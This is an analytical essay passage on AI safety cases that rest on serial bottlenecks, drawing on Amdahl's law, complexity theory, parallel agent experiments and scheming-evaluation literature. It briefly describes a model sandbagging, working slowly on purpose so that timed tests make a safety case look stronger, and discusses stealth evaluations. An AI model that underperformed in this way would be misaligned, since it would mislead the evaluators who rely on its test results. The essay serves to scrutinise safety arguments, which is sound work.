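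Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain which observations would make it invalid. For the billing system, a single instance finishing in 300 days would be one such observation. The recommendation helps only if the developer can still act on the observation. As Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it, so its safety case has to account for events further in the future.

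The argument needs all six premises to be true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and carry the probabilities through to the conclusion. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the six premises, and the premises were independent, the probability that all six were true would be only 53%. The model could still be safe if a premise were false, since a false premise removes the assurance without making a catastrophe likely. But to be 99.9% sure of the argument, a developer would need about 99.98% confidence in each premise.

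### When one instance never succeeds

P1 assumes that one instance can finish the task. If it never finishes, however long it works, T₁ does not exist, so speedup is undefined and Amdahl's law doesn't apply.

Even if one instance always fails at a task, a group may be able to finish it, so the failure doesn't justify setting T₁ to infinity. With an infinite T₁, any serial fraction above zero would give an infinite minimum completion time, and the developer would seem to have proved that no group can ever succeed. Suppose that one instance always fails at a mathematical proof with 500 separate cases because it loses track after about 50. Ten instances could take 50 cases each and finish in an afternoon. The single instance failed because it could not keep track of enough cases, not because the chain of steps was too long.

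Occasional success causes a similar problem. Suppose an attempt at the billing system takes 400 days and succeeds one time in a hundred. An instance that kept retrying would need 100 attempts on average, or 40,000 days, and a fifth of that is 8,000 days. Yet if 300 instances each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds within 400 days is about 95%. A successful attempt doesn't depend on earlier failures, so failed attempts don't belong in the serial chain. T₁ has to be the length of a successful attempt, and the developer has to address the probability of success separately.

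A failed test therefore tells the developer little until they know where the instance failed. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a way to find out. Evaluators draw a graph of the abilities that a dangerous capability requires, set tasks for each ability, estimate the model's probability of success at each task and combine the estimates. If the model never succeeds at a task, they can split it into smaller steps and estimate the probability from those. (Balesni and colleagues note that this last technique has its critics, and that evaluators rarely carry out every part of the procedure explicitly.)

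Splitting the task can show that the model can do every step but is unlikely to do them all in one run. Liang calculates that an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-step workflow. This agent would fail a proxy task of that length almost every time, even though it can do every part of it. The developer could add up the times for the individual steps to get a usable T₁, and the argument from a serial bottleneck would apply again. But its conclusion would then concern an agent whose failures look like lapses, which a group could catch by checking each step.

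The other possibility is that the model never succeeds at some step, however finely the evaluators divide the work around it. Then no T₁ exists, and the developer needs a different argument.

### Too slow, or unable at some step

That different argument claims that every route to the goal includes a particular step that no instance or group of instances can do. If that stays true throughout the deployment window, no group reaches the goal. The argument does not depend on how long the work takes, so it needs no deadline. If it is sound, the inability prevents the harm, whereas a serial bottleneck only delays it.

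The argument from inability at a step is weakest in its claim about groups. The argument from a serial bottleneck uses facts about the order of work to reach a conclusion about groups of every size, while the argument from inability at a step has to assume much of that conclusion, namely that a thousand instances can't do together what each fails to do alone. Sometimes this assumption is safe. Balesni and colleagues mention that anyone who knows how OpenAI built and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can conclude that it cannot process audio. A thousand copies can't process audio either, because the failure doesn't depend on how much work they do or how they divide it. In the proof with 500 cases, the failure does depend on these things. A developer who can't explain why an instance fails at a step can't know which kind of failure it is.

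DeepMind's scheming case, a published argument of the "unable" kind, holds that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The case doesn't mention a deadline, and it would fail in different places from an argument about speed. Barrett and colleagues challenged the claim that severe harm requires stealth by looking for severe harms that involved none. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one change passed through ordinary controls. These are good counterexamples to the claim that every route to severe harm requires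 stealth, but both were accidents, so they don't show that a model pursuing a harmful plan could manage without stealth for long.

They also judged that the evaluations moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. An argument about speed would face the same difficulty with T₁, which a developer also has to infer from tests.

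Developers who confuse the two arguments can end up using evidence for one to support the conclusion of the other. A model that is unable to do a whole job can still make the job much faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this sort of objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that models greatly accelerate AI research before they can automate all of it.

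### Why the argument attracts assessors

An assessor can't judge the capability of thousands of AI instances by counting them, because copies may coordinate unreliably and may also depend on tools, permissions and local information (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). A bound based on the order in which the work must be done doesn't require that count, and it spares the assessor expensive and inconclusive tests of large groups.

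It also seems to avoid the hardest questions about testing. Balesni and colleagues list the assumptions an inability argument needs about its evaluations, including that they cover every relevant ability, that they bring out close to the model's best performance, and that the model isn't sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A delay imposed by the outside world, such as the follow-up period of a vaccine trial, doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. This advantage is lost when the serial steps are the model's own thinking, because the developer has to time those steps by running the model. An instance that worked slowly on purpose would increase T₁ and make the safety case look stronger.

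The mathematics adds to the argument's appeal. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes seriality as "a hard upper bound" on the speedup from parallel work, and connects it to an established theory of problems that parallel computing apparently can't solve much faster. One of its examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the present states of its neighbours. The formula is equally reliable for the grid and the billing system, but the value of f is far less reliable for the billing system because a software project doesn't follow exact rules as the grid does.

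Assessors also get a margin they can express in days. Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety, ideally on a continuous scale, so that everyone can see how close a model is to a dangerous capability. "Eighty days against a deadline of sixty" meets that request better than a score on a set of exercises, but it may suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they judged that a number would imply a rigour the field did not yet have.

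Despite these attractions, nobody appears to have published a safety case that rests formally on a serial bottleneck, though a developer's risk report could contain an informal version. The main proposals for how to build such cases also lack the premise. Clymer and colleagues describe sixteen example arguments, none of which says that a group of AI systems is limited because its work must be done in order. The template by Goemans and colleagues has no claim about serial steps. Lee and colleagues divide arguments about limited capability into those that depend on controls around the system and those that depend on the model's internal behaviour, such as refusals. A serial bottleneck fits neither category, because the limit lies in the task. Developers do make other claims about speed. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's system card for its Mythos model put the overall uplift to the company's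 research and development at "well short of" a factor of two. That claim describes how much the model helps at present and sets no limit on what more instances could add.

The closest published argument is in Liang's preprint, which presents a simplified model and does not claim to be a safety case. Liang supposes that about 10% of scientific labour is serial insight and the rest is routine. By Amdahl's law, AI agents could then speed up science at most tenfold, so a century of biological progress would take at least ten years. In the terms used here, T₁ is 100 years and f is 0.1. Liang says this gives the five to ten years forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but a tenfold limit allows only the upper end of that range. Liang also infers from the bottleneck that a misaligned AI could not quickly develop new capabilities and that there would be warning signs. This reassurance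 applies only to new discoveries, because Liang expects AI systems to be very effective at exploiting existing knowledge, and counts known cyberattacks and known biology among the work that the bottleneck would not slow down.

Even the reassuring half depends on P2, which the model does not supply. Liang uses "serial" to mean the share of decisions for which the agent needs human judgement. The model treats those decisions as roughly independent, and when Liang adds more people to a project, the formula divides the human effort among them. The decisions are therefore a bottleneck only while human judgement is scarce. Liang also claims that each insight has to wait for the one before, which may well be true of much research, but Liang neither derives this from the model nor measures it.

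## Steps wrongly taken to be serial

P2 is the premise that at least a fraction f of the work must happen in sequence. If a developer overestimates f, a group may meet a deadline that the safety case rules out. Whether a step belongs in the serial chain depends on why it has to wait.

### Why a step may have to wait

A vaccine trial includes four different reasons for waiting. The statisticians need the infection counts before they can calculate how well the vaccine worked. The participants' immune systems take weeks to respond to a dose, whatever anyone does. The sponsor waits for the result of a small trial before starting a large one, because it uses the result to choose the dose. The rules also require the sponsor to wait for an ethics committee's approval before enrolling anyone.

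The ethics committee can delay only a sponsor who asks for its approval. Safety cases about misuse concern people who ignore rules, so a developer can't count time spent waiting for permission. Custom is an even weaker reason to treat steps as serial, and it is harder to notice. In the billing project, the company might move its customer records one region at a time only because its staff did so last time.

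Waiting for decisions limits a group only if the chain of decisions is long or its outcomes are hard to foresee. If the small trial could favour either of two doses, a rich enough sponsor could prepare large trials of both and drop one when the result arrived. Each further two-way decision doubles the number of branches, so N instances, one per branch, can work about log₂ N decisions ahead, which is about ten for a thousand instances and twenty for a million. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* describes a similar trade-off, in which a group guesses a whole chain of steps and checks them all in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

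Physical processes take a minimum time that applies to everyone. Antibodies, for example, take just as long to form when a trial's sponsor is careless. But a six-month follow-up is partly a standard of evidence, and someone willing to know less about side effects could stop after two months. A developer who relies on such a delay should count only the part that nobody could skip.

A worker has to wait for a missing input if they need that exact input and can't get it another way. Often they need much less. Once the format of a function's output is settled, a programmer can write another function that uses that output before the first function is finished, as the agents in the team experiments could.

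### Work, span and the choice of method

Computer scientists describe dependencies with a graph in which each step is a point and an arrow leads from it to every step that needs its result. The work, T₁, is the total time of all the steps, and the span, T∞, is the time along the longest chain of arrows. A group of N can't finish sooner than T₁ / N, because each member does only one step at a time. It also can't finish sooner than T∞, because the steps in a chain must be done in order. Wenzel (2020), in *Performance Metrics*, gives an example with 18 equal steps and a longest chain of nine, which no group can finish more than twice as fast as one worker.

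The serial fraction is the span divided by the work, here 9/18 or 0.5. In 1974 Richard Brent proved a limit in the other direction. If nobody stands idle while a step is ready, and coordination costs nothing, then

T_N ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞) / N

The right-hand side is the time Amdahl's formula gives. Four workers therefore need between nine and eleven units of time for Wenzel's 18 steps, depending on how much of the other work they can do alongside the chain.

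All of this is certain for a given graph, but the graph shows only one way of doing the task. Suppose a clerk adds up 1,024 invoices by keeping a running total. Each total needs the one before, so the graph is a single chain of 1,023 additions and f is 1. But the order of addition doesn't matter. A group can add the invoices in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The group still does 1,023 additions, but f is now about 0.01. To show that a task is serial, a developer has to rule out every such regrouping, including those that nobody has thought of.

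### The best case for real seriality

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, comes closest to doing this. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input size n. Within P is the class NC, which *Complexity of the Freezing Majority Rule with L-shaped Neighborhoods* (2025) describes as the problems with a fast parallel algorithm. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of n. Adding up invoices, for example, is in NC.

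A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P reduces to it by a translation that is easy to do in parallel. A fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from known inputs. Each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo report in the standard book on the subject, *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995), that P-complete problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions".

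*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* applies this theory to machine learning. Its main claim is that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. It names four kinds of problem as inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. Its rule of thumb is that a problem is probably serial if its graph is a long chain and skipping steps is difficult. The second condition is harder to check, because a problem like the clerk's running total can look like a long chain until somebody notices that the additions can go in any order.

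*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites experiments on mathematics questions in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among many short ones with the same token budget. On doctoral-level science questions, adding votes stopped helping after a point, while longer reasoning continued to help. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) offers an explanation. Sampling many answers is effectively a search for a good one, so once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. These results are decent evidence that many separate attempts can't replace longer reasoning. They are weaker evidence about a group whose members divide a problem and exchange results, because the attempts in these experiments were independent and each addressed the whole problem.

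### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has proved that NC is smaller than P. If the two classes were equal, every problem in P would have a fast parallel algorithm, so nothing in P would be inherently serial in this sense. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that its division between serial and parallel problems would then be invalid. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but according to *Quantum precomputation* (2025), the question has been open since 1981 and progress on lower bounds stalled over thirty years ago. The best known lower bound is a circuit depth of about 3 log₂ n, or roughly 60 layers of gates for an input of a million bits, which doesn't rule out very large speedups. *Quantum precomputation* also shows how to parallelize a family of quantum circuits called cascade circuits, which refutes a conjecture about them.

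NC is probably smaller than P, but even a proof would not help a developer much, because the theory describes the general case. Most instances that occur in practice may still have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough and easy to compute in parallel, as *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also acknowledges.

P-completeness also leaves room for large speedups. A method that cut n steps to √n, or a million steps to a thousand, would still be too slow to put the problem in NC, so the theory permits it. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) treats speedups of this size as a separate question and reports that nobody knows of one for the circuit value problem. The billing example needs a speedup of only 1.33 times to cut the minimum of 80 days to the 60-day deadline. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so it can't settle whether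 a speedup that small is possible.

### Recurrent networks

For years, researchers called recurrent neural networks "inherently sequential" because such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and computes each internal state from the one before. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave this as a reason for abandoning recurrence. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes how a large class of recurrent networks turned out not to be inherently sequential.

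The new methods begin by guessing all T states at once. If the rule for step t is s_t = f_t(s_{t−1}), processors can check every step of the guess simultaneously by calculating the mismatch s_t − f_t(s_{t−1}). They then replace each rule with a straight-line approximation near the guess. Processors can combine neighbouring straight-line rules in pairs, as with the clerk's invoices, and get through the whole chain in about log₂ T rounds. This produces a better guess, and the processors repeat the procedure until the mismatches are negligible.

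How many repetitions this takes depends on the network. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to whether small errors grow or shrink. If two runs start a small distance d apart, the distance after t steps is roughly d × e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. When λ is negative, errors die out, a few corrections are usually enough, and the total time can grow as slowly as (log T)². When λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and a tiny error early in the guess grows until the later steps are wrong. The paper compares chaotic systems to the weather, and predictable ones to an aeroplane that passes through rough air and still lands at the right airport.

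The tests covered nine chaotic systems with sequences of 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos, needed 30,000 repetitions, so the method gained nothing. A predictable system that estimates the Lorenz system's state from partial measurements needed three. The number also varied among the chaotic systems, and an electronic circuit with a slightly positive λ needed only 697. Each repetition also takes longer than one ordinary step. On a family of recurrent networks, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times as slow for chaotic ones.

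*ParaRNN* (2025) applies such methods to language models and concludes that they overcome the barrier to parallel training of nonlinear recurrent networks "even at scale". But *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists recurrent networks among the models that can't run in parallel. Both can be right, because the list concerns what recurrent networks can do in general, while the new methods are fast only for predictable networks. An assessor who applied the general statement to a particular network could badly overestimate f.

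A field can agree for decades that a computation is sequential without having good evidence for it, which is a reason for caution about expert opinion. Gonzalez finds that the ingredients of the method had existed for at least thirty years before two groups combined them in 2023. In 1973 Harold Stone published the technique of combining steps in pairs, and a 1989 paper on differential equations had almost everything else. Gonzalez thinks the delay was partly because the knowledge was scattered across several fields, and partly because the method was too demanding for earlier computers.

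### Puzzles built to be serial

Cryptographers sometimes want a computation to be slow, so they choose one that they believe parallel computing cannot shorten. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT designed a puzzle based on such a computation to protect a time capsule for 35 years. He introduced the idea in his slides for the opening ceremony, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019), by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

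Rivest's puzzle starts from the number 2. The solver squares it, divides the result by a published number n, keeps the remainder, squares that, and continues for about 80 trillion squarings. With n = 35 the results are 4, 16, 11, 16, 11 and so on, so anyone who sees the pattern can name the trillionth result at once. For Rivest's n, which is the product of two huge secret primes, the pattern is too long to find. But anyone who knows the primes can calculate the final result quickly, so Rivest never had to do the 80 trillion serial steps that the public must do to get the same answer.

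Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early. He ran an ordinary desktop processor for three years and three months, averaging about 780,000 squarings per second. A team called Cryptophage finished the following month after two months of computing, about twenty times as fast, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for one squaring fell much more than he had predicted.

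P2 held, because every solver who lacked the primes did the squarings in order. The failure was in the time per step, which affects T₁ and P3's requirement that no group does a serial step faster than the instance the developer timed. Rivest issued a replacement puzzle in 2019, and MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives its expected life as at least 15 years.

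Parallel computing did defeat a later group of designs. A verifiable delay function takes many sequential steps to compute, but others can check its answer quickly. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, wanted one as a source of random numbers that no participant could influence. The explicit security goal for its candidate, MinRoot, was that no attacker could compute the function more than twice as fast as the reference version, even with massive parallelism.

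*Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* (Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues) reports that a group of leading cryptographers took three days to refute the assumption that nobody could parallelize MinRoot's basic step. Two other designs, Sloth++ and VeeDo, depended on the same assumption. The step is taking a root of a number within a finite number system, which normally requires a long run of squarings. The attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. Millions of processors multiply the number by different factors whose roots are known, until one of the results splits into small primes. The attacker has already stored the roots of those primes and only has to multiply them together.

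For 256-bit numbers, the attack needs about 34 million processors and memory for about a trillion entries. The time it saves depends on how fast the processors can communicate. Larger numbers would stop this attack, but Herold and colleagues were more troubled that they didn't know what other attacks to look for. They advised against using delay functions in Ethereum for the time being.

The line between faster hardware and parallelism depends on how finely one divides the work. A squaring is one step in Rivest's puzzle, but a chip can process many digits of the number in parallel within that step. Herold and colleagues note that massive parallelism can slightly speed up even basic computations, and that cryptographers have little experience with this because it is so wasteful. The same thing happens in a safety case when several instances split a step that the developer counted as indivisible.

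These are favourable cases for a sequential bound, because the designers could choose any computation they liked and published it for others to attack. Under those conditions, repeated squaring has held up for decades, while MinRoot, which had received much less scrutiny, lasted about two years. Nobody chose the steps of a billing project because they were hard to parallelize, and hardly anyone has tested whether a company has to do them in the order it does.

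### Estimating f from a measured speedup

A developer who doesn't trust a drawing of the dependencies could try to measure f instead. Alan Karp, who had offered the prize for a 200-fold speedup, published a way to do this with Horace Flatt in 1990, in *Measuring parallel processor performance*. They ran Amdahl's formula backwards. If N workers achieve a speedup of s, the estimated serial fraction is

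e = (1/s − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Suppose five agents finish a task 2.5 times as fast as one. The Karp–Flatt estimate of the serial fraction, e, is then (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.25, and the ceiling on speedup appears to be 4. But if dependencies make only a fraction f = 0.1 of the work serial, the real ceiling is 10. Without overhead, the five agents would have needed 28% of the single-agent time. They took 40% because of messages, conflicts and waiting, and the Karp–Flatt estimate counts that extra 12% as serial work.

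Karp and Flatt included overhead on purpose, because Amdahl's formula overestimates speedup without it, as a course at Colorado State University (2019) teaches. Including it helps an engineer decide how many processors to buy, but in a safety case it makes a team's bad organisation look like evidence of safety. If the team is slower than one agent, e is greater than 1, which is impossible for a share of the work.

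Repeating the measurement with teams of different sizes can expose the problem. Lecturers at HPI, a German computing institute, teach the rule that if e grows with N, the cause is overhead. As an example, give the 400-day billing project a true f of 0.1, and suppose that every instance after the first adds 12 days of coordination:

| Instances | Days taken | Speedup | Estimated serial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
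| 2 | 232 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 184 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 166 | 2.41 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 160 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 184 | 2.17 | 0.40 |

The estimate rises by 0.03 for each instance, and a straight line through the points gives the true value, 0.1, at zero instances. Real measurements would be much noisier, and the points fall on a straight line only because of how the example is constructed.

The test can also miss overhead altogether. If a team of any size needed 40 days of planning that a single instance could skip, the estimate would be 0.225 with five instances and 0.201 with a hundred. It would settle near 0.2 and look like a property of the task, even though a better-organised team might plan in two days.

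The estimate can also be too low, which is the safe direction. In the translation example, ten instances that did other work alongside the serial chain could reach a speedup of 10, which gives an estimate of zero although f is 0.1. So a Karp–Flatt figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true fraction. A developer can use it to spot a mistake in a dependency diagram, but not to establish P2, which requires a lower bound.

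### Forty days instead of eighty

The original billing estimate put the serial work at 80 of the 400 days, so f was 0.2 and no group could meet the 60-day deadline. Suppose an assessor reviews the stages of the move and finds that half were done in sequence only by custom. The records for different regions don't depend on each other, so several instances could move them at the same time. The true chain then takes 40 days and f is 0.1.

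The minimum completion time falls to 40 days, well inside the deadline. The other 360 days of work can be shared among instances, so by Amdahl's formula 18 instances finish in 40 + 360/18 = 60 days, and a hundred finish in less than 44. This reverses the conclusion, although T₁, the deadline and the model are unchanged. A developer who had relied on the measured speedup of five instances would have been further off, estimating a serial fraction of 0.25 and a minimum of 100 days.

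The threshold for f is D / T₁, here 60/400 or 0.15. Each error of 0.01 in f changes the minimum time by four days, so an estimate of 0.2 leaves room for an error of less than 0.05. That is a small margin for a number that depends on someone's judgement about which steps could have been done in another order.

Defenders of the bound can reply that plans also hide dependencies. Tasks that look independent turn out to need each other's results, as when the four appendices in the *SquidAgent* textbook project had to cite theorems by their exact numbers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives a related example from video prediction. A model that has the position and speed of every object can easily compute the next frame, but if it loses track of an object that has moved out of view, it has to replay the motion from the last reliable observation. An instance that joins a project halfway through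 may likewise have to reconstruct much of what came before. If such dependencies are common, the true f is higher than the plan suggests and the bound is safer than it looks.

The reply is correct about many projects, but overestimates and underestimates of f don't cancel. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 0.2 and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The average minimum is still 80 days, but there is a 25% chance that f is at or below 0.15, in which case a large enough group can meet the deadline. Hidden dependencies help the safety case only if the developer can find them and show that no group can avoid them. Many can be avoided once somebody knows about them. For example, the four appendices could have been done in parallel if the lead agent had fixed the theorem numbers in advance.

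## Reorganising the task to avoid the bottleneck

P3 is the premise that any group of instances must do the same work in the same order. It can fail even when every step of a plan needs the result of the one before, because a group may choose another plan with a shorter chain of dependent steps. A developer is likely to time the wrong plan, since the best plan for one instance is often a poor one for a group.

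### More work in less time

A shop wants a running total of its sales after each of eight days. As with the clerk's invoices, the obvious method is to add the eight days' sales in a single chain, which takes 7 additions, so f is 1. But the shop needs every running total, not just the last.

A group can still finish sooner by using another algorithm. In the first round, workers add to each figure the one before it. In the second they add the figure two places back, and in the third the figure four places back.

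| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

The last row holds the running totals. The rounds take 7, 6 and 4 additions, or 17 in all. The additions within a round don't depend on each other, so seven workers finish in the time of three additions instead of seven. A compromise between the two methods takes 11 additions in four rounds. With about a million numbers, the fast method needs 20 rounds but about 19 times as many additions as the obvious one.

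A single worker would need 17 units of time with the fast method instead of 7, so it has no reason to use it. A developer who timed one instance on this task would see the seven-step chain however often they repeated the test, and f × T₁ would be 7 even though a group can finish in 3.

### Starting the next step on a guess

When a step needs the result of the one before, a second instance can guess that result and start at once. Take two steps that each last a time t. If the guess is right, both steps are complete after t. If it is wrong, someone has to redo the second step, and the pair takes 2t, the same as without guessing. When the guess is right with probability q, the average time is

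q × t + (1 − q) × 2t = t(2 − q)

At q = 0.8 this is 1.2t, a saving of 40%. The average work rises from 2t to 2.2t, because the group throws away a step one time in five.

Language models already work this way. A model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. But it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, keeps those before the first rejection and supplies the next token itself. The Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias described the technique in 2022 and reported that it made a large model two to three times as fast. Their rule for accepting tokens leaves the output's probability distribution unchanged.

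If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability q, a draft of k tokens yields on average 1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ tokens per pass. With q = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.36. If drafting takes a fifth as long as the pass, the speedup is 3.36/1.2, or 2.8. Longer drafts help less and less, and the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − q), which is 5 here, even if drafting takes no time. Speculation is therefore also bounded, but its bound depends on how predictable each step is. If a developer's serial steps consist of the model's own thinking, speculation can cut T₁ by half or more without changing what the model can do.

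The average time is also the wrong figure to compare with a deadline. Suppose the 80 serial days of the billing project are four stages of 20 days. A group guesses how each of the first three stages will leave the records and starts all four stages at once on copies. The work takes 20 days if every guess is right, and each wrong guess adds another 20. If each guess independently has a 30% chance of being right, the group needs 62 days on average, which is over the 60-day deadline. But it misses the deadline only if all three guesses are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so about two groups in three would finish in time.

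### Dividing one job by means of a reference

In February 2026, 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on a task they could not divide. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes assigning them to write a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into processor instructions. The agents shared one codebase. Each claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged the result and moved on to another task.

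For most of the project, dividing the work was easy. The test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could take a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This approach failed on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because compiling it was effectively one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

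Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This let agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some dependencies remained because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs took another technique.

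The old plan had a real dependency: with only their own compiler, the agents had to fix the current bug before they could see the next one. GCC removed the dependency by supplying working versions of everything an agent was not testing. A developer would have estimated f as near zero while the agents were working through the test suites, and near one during the stall.

Carlini's account shows that a job can change from indivisible to divisible, but it gives no speedup to put into a formula. Carlini does not report how long the stall lasted or how much faster the work went afterwards, and no single agent attempted the same project for comparison. The method also needs a working version of what the group is trying to build. In the billing project, that is the old system, where the company could test each new module. A group attempting something nobody has built before would have to find another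 way to isolate its mistakes.

### Overlapping stages at financial risk

A vaccine developer usually finishes a small safety trial before paying for a large one, and waits for the large trial's results before making doses in quantity. Waiting avoids wasting money on later steps if the vaccine fails. In 2020 governments and companies accepted that risk and started later steps before earlier ones had finished.

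Moderna began its first human trial on 16 March 2020, when it gave the first dose. It began a mid-sized trial on 29 May and a trial of about 30,000 people on 27 July, while it was still following participants in the first one. In August, with the large trial under way, the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. The regulator authorised emergency use on 18 December, and doses shipped within days because manufacturing had begun before the result was known.

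Manufacturing doses during the trial saves time but risks money. If the trial lasts a months and manufacturing b months, doing them in sequence takes a + b months, and doing them together takes the longer of the two. The expected cost is the chance that the trial fails multiplied by the cost of the wasted doses. Larger trials also saved time, because researchers have to wait until enough participants have caught the disease, and a trial of 30,000 people reaches that number in about a tenth of the time that a trial of 3,000 needs.

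In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months. That matches the time from Moderna's first trial to its emergency authorisation, though full approval came in January 2022. In a later essay he writes that the regulatory pipeline usually takes seven to eight years. Overlapping stages don't explain the whole difference, because researchers had been developing the underlying technology for years and infections were so common in late 2020 that the trials produced results quickly.

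### Amodei on working around bottlenecks

Amodei made a general claim of this kind in 2024. He lists several factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, and laws and habits. He expects them to limit powerful AI heavily at first, but thinks that over time "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", with a few exceptions such as physical laws. One of his examples is a new experimental method that lets biologists learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

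In the same essay, Amodei says that a major project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce, because experiments take time and often build on one another. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. He adds that a constraint that is hard in the short run may soften later. A developer with a short deployment window could accept this and still rely on a bottleneck, provided that nobody finds a way around it within the window. Amodei says the key question is how fast intelligence gets around such limits, and he answers it field by field with rough estimates like the one for biology.

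Amodei has since talked about bottlenecks more as obstacles to remove. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he wrote in January 2026, argues that slow adoption by businesses will "merely buy us time", and that developers fix almost every weakness that users notice in AI models, often within a few months. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the following month, he cited Amdahl's law to explain why Anthropic has to remove whatever still prevents AI from speeding up its own development. He expected the result to be "extremely fast, but not instant". In May he used the law more conventionally. As Fortune (2026) explained it, his point was that the human part of a job becomes the constraint once AI does the rest.

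Amodei gives the most detailed examples in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he expects that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow steps in drug testing. Toxicity predictions could remove the need to test a drug on several animal species. Comparison groups constructed from data could let trials recruit fewer patients, and early biological signs could stand in for outcomes that take years to appear. Each of these would remove a step rather than speed it up. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting such methods, which suggests he doesn't consider them proven.

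By the autumn, Amodei's concern had shifted to AI development going too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The mathematician Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the wait absurdly short. If there are six more generations of Claude, as he assumes, it would add 84 days. The wait is a serial step that a developer adds on purpose, and it slows only the developers that observe it.

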